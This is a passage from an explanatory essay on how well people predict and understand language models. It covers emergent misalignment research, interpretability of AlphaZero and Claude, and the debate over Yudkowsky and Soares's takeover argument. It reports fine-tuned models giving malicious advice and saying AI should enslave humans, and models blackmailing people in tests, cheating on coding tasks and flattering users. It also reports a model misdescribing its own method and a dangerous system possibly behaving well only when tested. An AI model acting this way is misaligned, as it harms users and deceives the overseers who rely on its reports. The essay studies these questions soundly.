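McCoy and colleagues consider this consistent with their approach, since o1 was probably trained both to reason and to predict words. However, they had also thought the new training might remove the pattern, and that result could also have fit the approach. The o1 test therefore supports their approach less strongly than the original experiments do.

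Later work has mostly supported the prediction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) says that experiments on a range of models and tasks bear it out. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a way of writing better instructions for models, cites evidence that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B decoded shifts of 1, 3 and 13 well but did worse with less common ones. Its method helped most with the uncommon shifts and also improved the results of some of the weaker reasoning models. But these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the strongest systems of 2026 may no longer have this weakness. A model that can write and run a short decoding program can also avoid the problem.

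### How people generalise from a model's answers

Most people who use a language model know nothing about training pressures and judge it by the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this by asking them to estimate the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

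When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs changed nobody's mind. The revisions people did make followed regular patterns, and BERT, a small language model, learned to predict when they would happen. BERT estimated that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's opinion, and a right answer 32%. People also seemed to treat failure on an easy question as a bad sign for harder ones, but to infer little from success on an easy question.

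We can sensibly expect a person who solves one problem to solve easier or very similar ones. If a colleague can solve problems in advanced calculus, you can safely assume that she can add. But Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly answered an economics question about saving and then got a basic sum wrong. It also worked out which position a footballer called Claire was playing after several players had swapped places, but failed on an almost identical question about her teammate Alice.

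Vafa and colleagues measured how badly such surprises could mislead people by comparing the actual answers of eight models with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. A person who gives a model a chance *b* of being right scores *b* if it is right and *α*(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, so a larger *α* puts more weight on avoiding misplaced trust. An *α* of 1 suits someone who will use the model whenever its chance of being right seems above 50%, and an *α* of 99 suits someone who insists on 99%.

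GPT-4 was the most predictable of the eight models at the 50% threshold, scoring 0.569 on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, compared with 0.466 for the small model Alpaca. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored lowest, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because it makes them overconfident.

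The gap at the higher threshold is small, however. With *α* at 99, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong. Scores of 0.38 and 0.39 therefore mean that, for all eight models, people would on average have expected a little over a 60% chance of success on questions where the model failed. So the study is better evidence that people could not tell where any of the models would fail than that they misjudged GPT-4 in particular. Respondents also saw only one answer at a time, whereas someone who has used a model for months may have learned where it goes wrong.

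### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can also fail to predict how a model will respond to training they designed themselves. In an experiment first described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw, with no warning to the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were malicious, including dangerous advice and statements that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A system is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its makers intend. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training requests asked for insecure code for a security class.

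Before publishing, the researchers surveyed experts about what they expected. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the survey was pre-registered, with the plan recorded in advance, and that the experts failed to predict the result. Turner, Soligo and colleagues call the result "highly unexpected" in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Asking beforehand was important because people who know a result tend to think they would have guessed it. But researchers are most likely to run such a survey when they have found something strange, so we can't infer from this one how often experts are wrong about fine-tuning in general.

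Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect without insecure code, by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with suggestions that began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd advice.

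Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by giving it higher scores for inaccurate answers. A score contains far less information than thousands of written examples, but training on scores had the same effect. The model sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues suggest that it had already learned how malicious characters behave from its original training text, and that the new training only brought this out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of similar features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

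This explanation makes the result much less strange. If you learned that a programmer had been secretly leaving security holes in his customers' software, you might well distrust him in other matters too. The experts might have predicted the result better if they had thought of the model as imitating a person. A system trained on human writing may reproduce human patterns for reasons we can state and test, although anthropomorphism does mislead people who expect a machine to share human feelings.

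Researchers still disagree about the cause and extent of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that models can learn to misbehave only in the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, fine-tuned models on two sets of harmless but unusual preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of the coherent answers were misaligned, similar to the 4% that another study found after training on insecure code. If that result holds up, the idea that models learn to act like villains can't explain every case.

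The size of the effect also varies a good deal. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* notes that the most misaligned open model in the original research misbehaved only 6% of the time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data misbehaved in 27% to 35% of their answers to prompts from other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate can change substantially when a different system grades the same answers. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary human-written data instead of synthetic examples, they found broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or fine-tuning had made it slightly incoherent.

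Researchers have begun to predict some details of emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. They could look for this signal only because Betley and colleagues had already discovered the effect.

### Did earlier writers expect machines to grasp human values?

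Some predictions about AI are worded so loosely that people can't agree whether they failed. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4's behaviour should have made Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger more optimistic about alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want. All three were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

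He pointed to stories the institute's researchers had told. In one by Yudkowsky, a man asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building, and the genie may do so by hurling her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, generally did what people meant.

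Barnett claimed that the researchers had expected two difficulties, and that the first had turned out to be easier than they thought. The first was to specify human values in a form that people could inspect and use, so that they could ask whether an outcome was good and get a reliable answer. The second was to make an AI care about the answer. Barnett argued that the first difficulty was on its way to being solved, because GPT-4 could already judge outcomes nearly as well as an ordinary person. He stressed that he was not accusing the researchers of thinking that an AI would fail to understand human values.

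Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict human judgements. He had emphasised the complexity of human values because designers would need to get all of it into the machine's preferences, not just its knowledge. He compared progress in predicting human judgements to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. Soares replied that answering everyday moral questions as well as a person is a long way from identifying goals that a far more powerful system could safely pursue.

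Barnett asked for something specific that people could do but models still couldn't do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on data from 1990 or earlier and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the model to come up with the indirect proposals researchers have made since, such as having a machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He added that this would be only a loose test of the ability in question.

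Both sides largely agreed about what GPT-4 could do but disagreed about what the older essays had predicted. Those essays gave no dates or test scores that could settle the matter. The record is clearer on the predicted order of abilities. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people in science. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised another person's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". GPT-4 understood sentences well enough to follow most instructions but was nowhere near controlling Earth's destiny.

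Yudkowsky's defence was that the path to a result is harder to predict than the result. This can be true, as it is in chess, but we can check a prediction about who will win a chess match once the match ends. Yudkowsky's main predictions are about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, so the available evidence is about the path, which he admits he didn't foresee.

A year later, Barnett restated his point more simply. He said that around 2015, many people who wrote about AI safety expected a general AI to follow a programmed goal rigidly, to the point of disaster, whereas language models usually do what the user intends. This is a fair description of how chatbots respond to ordinary requests. But emergent misalignment is a reason not to generalize too far from it, because training on a few thousand bad examples can turn a helpful model into one that recommends bank robbery.

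### Which predictions succeeded

People have predicted language models best when they knew what training optimised and were predicting something close to it. Training directly reduces the loss, so a curve fitted to the losses of small models also predicted the loss of a large one. Learning to predict text leads almost as directly to a tendency to produce probable text, so McCoy and colleagues could predict how that tendency would affect performance on tasks involving ciphers and word lists. Neither prediction required knowing how the model worked inside.

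To forecast benchmark scores, experts also had to infer which problems a model could solve from how well it predicted text. They correctly expected scores to improve but misjudged how fast. Vafa's respondents had even less information and relied on how abilities go together in people. But people learn to add before they learn calculus, while a language model learns both from the same mass of text.

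Emergent misalignment surprised experts who knew how fine-tuning works, yet within months researchers had a plausible explanation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in August 2026 and also found behaviour that people had not foreseen but could largely explain afterwards. Explanations are easy to make up once the result is known, so a good one should also predict something new. Wang and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. They associate a feature inside the model with a toxic character, and this feature sometimes revealed misalignment before their ordinary tests did.

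We can fail to predict a mind even when it isn't superior to ours. The experts in the survey could outthink GPT-4o in many ways, but they didn't foresee how training it on 6,000 pieces of bad code would change it. Like the scientist visiting the Cambrian, they had trouble predicting what a process would produce.

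## Can people come to understand machines that think differently?

Experts didn't foresee emergent misalignment, but researchers could partly explain it afterwards by comparing the model to a person playing a villain. Such comparisons help only if the model resembles a person in the relevant ways. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen explained why he expects these comparisons to fail for a mind very unlike ours.

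### Understanding by having a twin

Benson-Tilsen thinks we usually understand someone else's thought by having a similar thought in a similar mental setting. He calls this gemini modelling, because one thought is the twin of the other. For example, when your colleague walks towards the kitchen with an empty coffee cup, you can guess what she wants because you both associate cups with coffee, thirst and washing-up.

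A mind very different from ours might use a familiar-looking thought in unfamiliar ways. Suppose a machine enters an internal state whenever it sees a cup, and an engineer labels that state "cup." She expects it to relate to drinking, but the machine uses it to estimate how long people have been in the room. Her label correctly describes what triggers the state, but it will mislead her about what the machine does next.

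This leads Benson-Tilsen to a dilemma about the first AI that can do almost every task as well as a competent human:

- If it works inside much as people do, its makers could quickly make it far more capable. They could give it room for more ideas at once, or copy one useful way of thinking into thousands of minds. It could also get feedback on problems that take a person a whole lifetime.
- If it doesn't work as people do, we will find it hard to understand, and therefore hard to align. People could still get used to how it behaves, but he expects this familiarity to let them down once the machine applies its abilities in new settings.

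The two halves of the dilemma overlap. Engineers can copy software whether or not it thinks like a person, and Benson-Tilsen expects rapid progress in either case. He also recognises that a system could resemble us in many ways and differ in many others.

He allows some exceptions, such as law, negotiation and proof, where a thought's consequences depend little on the rest of the mind that has it. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how its author found it, and a landlord can hold a tenant to a lease without sharing any of the tenant's reasons for signing.

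People can also understand a creature without having thoughts that match its own. Biologists worked out what makes a tick drop from its twig by experimenting on ticks. Benson-Tilsen accepts that people might use similar methods to learn how an alien mind works, but expects this to be hard because we still can't explain most of what makes humans intelligent. He adds that his whole argument may be wrong. Researchers have tried both approaches on real systems, teaching people a machine's concepts and tracing how a machine reaches its answers.

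### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, McGrath and colleagues detected many human chess concepts in its network, as they report in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), later published in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

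AlphaZero's network turns each position into long lists of numbers, one list per layer, and the program then searches through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gives the preferred line a higher score at each step:

*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line, *z*⁻ is its activity along a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. In a network with three neurons, for example, the activity might be (5, 2, 7) on the preferred line and (1, 2, 9) on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) would then give the preferred line a score of 5 and the rejected one a score of 1. Many lists of weights usually work, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight,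 which tends to leave most of the weights at zero. They treated each such list as a candidate concept.

Most candidate concepts were useless for teaching, because people already knew them or because they applied to only one position. The researchers therefore used two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the finished one in positions where the concept applied. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students improved more this way than when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. But an early AlphaZero is about as similar to the finished program as a student could be, so a concept that passed might still be too strange for people.

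To test for novelty, the researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns of activity and the grandmasters' games produced 7,857, although the positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns produced by AlphaZero's games than from those produced by the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

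The four grandmasters who took part had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without names or descriptions of the concepts, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
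| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This looks like a waste of time, but the pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen, which players usually value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 points together, and still have the better position. If the pawn had stayed on h7, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

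Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but a cruder test gives a less clear result. If studying had no effect, and each of the ten concepts on which results changed was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would rise about 5.5% of the time (56 times in 1,024).

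The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from learning that the answers would be strange. Because AlphaZero's move counted as the correct answer, the grandmasters may have learned to predict AlphaZero without becoming stronger players. The researchers fairly describe the study as a proof of concept.

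The study is still some evidence against the pessimist's argument. AlphaZero, which is much better than people at chess, used ideas that top grandmasters found unnatural, and some of them apparently learned to use those ideas too. This fits Benson-Tilsen's account, because the grandmasters already shared much of AlphaZero's setting. They knew the rules, the goal and thousands of typical positions, so they could pick up a new idea from a few examples even though the researchers struggled to put it into words. A beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

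In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give a more pessimistic account of another network that plays at grandmaster level. They tried to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's activity. In early layers they succeeded up to 85% of the time, but by layer 15 of 18 the rate was usually between 50% and 65%, not far above guessing. They conclude that the deeper layers think in an alien way. But the last layers have to produce a move, and the network may discard information it no longer needs for that, which would also make a concept hard to detect.

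### How a language model adds

People can also try to understand a machine's mechanism without learning to think as it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached some of its answers. A single neuron in such a model often has several unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret. So the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", each of which is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

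The researchers worked out which features influenced which others, then checked the results by changing the original model's activity. For example, when the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

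To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at the same time:

- One route estimated the size of the answer. It treated the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, and concluded that the sum was near 92.
- The other route found the last digit. One number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum had to end in 5.

Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. This doesn't match what the researchers had found inside the model.

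Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model's training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to do them through many small adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Nothing in this second process forced its method to match its explanation. People also give wrong accounts of their own skills. Many cyclists say they turn left by steering left, although they first steer slightly to the right.

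The model's self-report would have misled anyone who relied on it. Its real method was hidden and unexpected, but simple enough for a ten-year-old to follow. A shopper might do much the same by estimating that two items cost a little over £90 and then working out the last digit.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic questions. In one case, the model had to supply the publication year for a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. As Benson-Tilsen's account would lead us to expect, someone who had studied only arithmetic questions might have thought the feature had nothing to do with bibliographies.

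The researchers' tools gave them satisfactory insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small part of what the model was doing. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model from 2024, so we can't tell from the study whether people could follow the methods of the much more capable systems companies have built since.

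### What a model can put into words

If a model can misreport how it adds, how much of its processing can it report at all? Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated this in several Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its work in separate unconscious processes, and that a thought becomes reportable when the brain makes it available to many of them.

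Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a model's activity at one layer would affect the words it produces, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Here *h*_ℓ is the list of numbers that makes up the activity at that layer, and *h*_final is the list at the last layer, from which the model produces its next word. They averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts so that effects peculiar to one sentence would mostly cancel out. Multiplying the current activity by *J*_ℓ, and then converting the result into words as the last layer would, gives a ranked list of words that the model is ready to produce, though not necessarily next.

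For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The model copied the sentence correctly, but in the middle of the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens at several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the lens, followed by "seven" in later layers.

They call the part of a model's activity that the lens picks out the J-space. It accounts for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation. To test whether it matters for reporting, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then changed its activity before it answered. When they swapped in the J-space part of a different sport's representation, that sport usually became one of the model's five most likely answers. Across all categories, these swaps worked 59%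 of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped in the rest of the representation, scaled to the same strength.

According to Anthropic's summary of the research, a model with its J-space blocked could still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but could no longer do more complex reasoning. The model can also use information that isn't in its J-space. When it continued a sentence that needed an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when somebody asked which part of speech would come next. Children similarly put adjectives in the right place for years before they learn what an adjective is.

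Gurnee and colleagues admit that the lens, in its basic form, detects only concepts that match a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. This seriously limits its use for judging how alien a model is, because it would miss any concept for which people have no word and so can't show how many such concepts the model has.

The researchers also work for the company that makes the models. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the global workspace in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged questions with one of the researchers during the study, which changed partly in response. Their commentary is therefore a form of expert review, not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that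 anyone can inspect. It adds that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. We are therefore no closer to one of the four kinds of understanding, knowing what a mind's experience is like, than we were with Nagel's bat.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If very different networks came to represent the world in the same way, a machine wouldn't need a human-like design to share our concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to the ideal reality that Plato believed lay behind appearances.

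Two networks may describe the same thing with different quantities of numbers in a different order, so researchers can't simply compare the numbers. Instead, they compare which things each network treats as similar. Suppose we have 1,001 photographs with captions. A vision model processes the photographs, and a language model reads the captions. For each photograph, we list the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and then do the same for its caption in the language model. The overlap between the two models is:

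overlap = average of (number of items on both lists) / 10

Huh and colleagues found that vision models and language models agree more as they get larger, even though one kind learns from images and the other from text. To measure agreement, they compared the ten items a vision model represents as most similar to a photograph with the ten a language model represents as most similar to its caption. If the two lists for a photograph of a spaniel on a beach share three items, that photograph contributes 0.3 to the average score. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the other 1,000 items would share only 0.1 items on average, an overlap of 0.01.

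*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what Huh and colleagues think the models converge on. It depends on how much more often two events, *a* and *b*, occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln( *P*(*a*, *b*) / [*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)] )

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. If it rains on 10% of days and your neighbour carries an umbrella on 10% of days, the two would coincide by chance on 1% of days. If they coincide on 8%, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is ln 8, or about 2.1. Under this proposal, a good model's representations of rain and umbrellas would reflect this number, whether it learned about them from photographs or from novels.

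*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that models come to represent things alike but rejects this explanation. It objects that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations could not converge on them. Huh and colleagues might reply that the models converge on an accurate description of those probabilities, but they would then have to specify what form the description takes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is still no agreement about what the models converge on, and that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when researchers measure similarity by shared neighbours.

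A more basic worry is that some of the similarity may be accidental. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the original evidence on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), they argue that larger models have more room for chance correlations, which could account for part of the apparent convergence. Two long books will share more phrases than two short ones, even if neither author has read the other. One way to check is to shuffle the captions, so that the spaniel is paired with a caption about a bridge. Any similarity that survives the shuffling must be due to chance.

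*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds a problem from philosophy. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small pellets that an experimenter flicks past it. We could interpret the state in its brain as meaning "fly" or "fly or pellet", and we can't tell which is right just from the state's correlation with flies. Similarly, two networks might group the same photographs for different reasons. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to study how each network uses its representations in particular tasks.

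*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to brains, reasoning that if brains represent the same underlying reality, language models should resemble brain activity more closely as they grow and improve. But even a close match would be hard to interpret, because people wrote the text that the models learned from. Photographs pose the same problem, since people decide what to photograph and how to caption it. Models trained on such data could converge on how *humans* see the world, and a mind that learned from other data might not converge with them.

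AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned without human games. The human concepts in its network are some evidence that a task can lead different minds to the same ideas, as Minsky expected. But chess is a narrow domain with rules that people invented, and even there AlphaZero developed ideas that grandmasters found unnatural.

### Alien inside, or only in speech?

A language model could write like a person because it works like one in some respects, or because it has learned to produce similar text by different means. Lindsey and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that the resemblance extends to how the model works. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as language-independent, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms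 found using an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. It seems to have something like a general idea of an opposite, although English still works as its default language.

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyme. The model produces one word at a time, but the word "rabbit" was already active before it began the second line, and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in each of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Many human poets also choose the rhyme first. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, though their tools may have missed some.

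The best evidence on the other side is how the model added 36 and 59. It explained its work in human terms, but the method it used wasn't quite human. The J-space also gives this view some support, since most of the model's activity lies outside it and we have no ready way to put that activity into words. A system could in principle have a thin layer of human concepts on top of processing that no person would recognise. But processing we can't yet interpret isn't necessarily alien. The model's way of adding was also hidden until Lindsey and colleagues traced it and found that it was simple.

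Current models therefore don't fit neatly on either side of Benson-Tilsen's dilemma. They resemble us in more than their speech, and the resemblance seems closest in the processing they can put into words. People can't report most of what goes on in their own brains either, but they usually understand each other anyway because their unreported processing is similar too. We can't assume that a model's is similar to ours, so even when a familiar word appears in its J-space, we have to check what the word is connected to.

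Researchers can check whether a machine's simple concepts resemble ours. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can go on to give the country's capital, currency or continent, so its idea of France has at least some of the connections that ours does. A concept such as honesty would be much harder to check, because it affects what a person does in countless situations, including many that nobody has thought to test.

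## What does this imply for forecasts of advanced AI?

Researchers can test what a current model's idea of France is connected to, because they have the model in front of them. People who forecast advanced AI are talking about systems that nobody has built. Many of them start from the thought that such a system might be as alien to us as we would be to a trilobite, but they draw three different conclusions from it:

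- Nobody can forecast what such a system would do.
- Such a system would destroy us.
- We needn't fear that such a system would seek power, because only creatures like us want power.

### Refusing to forecast

The most sweeping refusal to forecast is Vinge's claim that the world after the singularity is unknowable. Bostrom objected that this would make it pointless to prepare for it. A more common refusal is to reject numerical forecasts. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* criticises "P(doom)", AI researchers' name for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. It contrasts this with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his figure by redoing the sums, but we have no comparable records of civilisations that built superintelligence.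 This is a good reason to treat a P(doom) of 17% as a summary of somebody's opinion, but we still have to make such judgements. A government that allows a company to train a more powerful system is acting as if the risk were low enough, even if no official writes down a number.

People also tend to reject only the forecasts they dislike. If a minister dismisses warnings of disaster because nobody can know what a superintelligence would do, she can't then assure voters that it will be safe. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which defends a well-known pessimistic book, also argues that the difficulty of knowing how AI will go counts against extreme confidence in either direction.

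### Expecting disaster

The book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think there is one easy call to make about the future of AI, which is that people who build a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

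1. Anything like current training will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour during training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that humans would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and get what it wants most.

Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, the result will be a world that is basically worthless to humans.

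Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting other things, and they invented ice cream and birth control once they had the means. Someone who knew only what natural selection favours would probably not have predicted either invention.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict", yet they predict the outcome. These claims are compatible, because you can be nearly certain that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which number will win. But that certainty comes from knowing how the draw works, and nobody draws minds at random. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to think that an AI's favourite world would have no people in it. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* gives two central ones: humans are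 almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. An AI that liked being thanked, for example, could build a device that thanks it more often than people do, using fewer resources. It is harder to say whether an AI would care about us a little, and the answer depends on what training does.

### What today's chatbots tell us

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book for offering parables instead of evidence. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. They did find six pieces of evidence in the book's online appendix, including cases of models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming tasks, flattering users and drawing some of them into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares present these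 as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the evidence fits human drives better.

The blackmail is weak evidence about whether AI minds are human-like or alien, because instrumental convergence means either kind might resist being replaced and so resort to blackmail. The flattery is also weak evidence, because Karpathy's account of how companies train and select chatbots explains it without assuming anything about how human they are inside.

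Barnett and colleagues also point out that most chatbots behave well most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so we can learn little from their friendliness about what lies underneath. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare a chatbot's personalities to masks and ask what decides which mask it wears. They note that ChatGPT says nobody should egg on a person who is psychotic, and then does it. Barnett and colleagues think this kind of suspicion could discredit anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible. This is true of coworkers, but we know a great deal about people who bake, and the two sides disagree about whether we can rely on similar knowledge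 about AIs.

Carlsmith objects, more convincingly, that people worried about AI often treat bad behaviour as evidence of danger but don't treat good behaviour as evidence of safety. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system would fail a certain test 20% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. If the system fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 80%. If it passes, the chance falls to about 46%. So a pass is evidence of safety, but it is much weaker than the evidence of danger from a failure. After ten passes on independent tests, the chance would be down to about 15%. However, if a dangerous system could recognise the tests and behave well during them, it would pass as often as a safe one, and the passes would not be evidence of safety.

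The comparison with evolution is also disputed. Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection can change a brain only through the genome, which doesn't record what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child. If everyone around a child considers lending money at interest immoral, the child will very probably agree. But a child starts with a human brain, and some children raised among people who thought so have still grown up to lend money at interest. Carlsmith adds that a language model learns what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in training, so later training can draw on those concepts. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors aim at genetic fitness in the same way, because they had no concept of it.

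In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger says that the argument does not rely on evolution. He thinks current models already show many conflicting drives, and that companies patch the symptoms without understanding the causes. For example, a patch may fail when a user switches to Portuguese. This is evidence that good behaviour can be shallow, but not that every AI's deeper aims would leave no room for people. According to a Lawfare review, the book's thesis is unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

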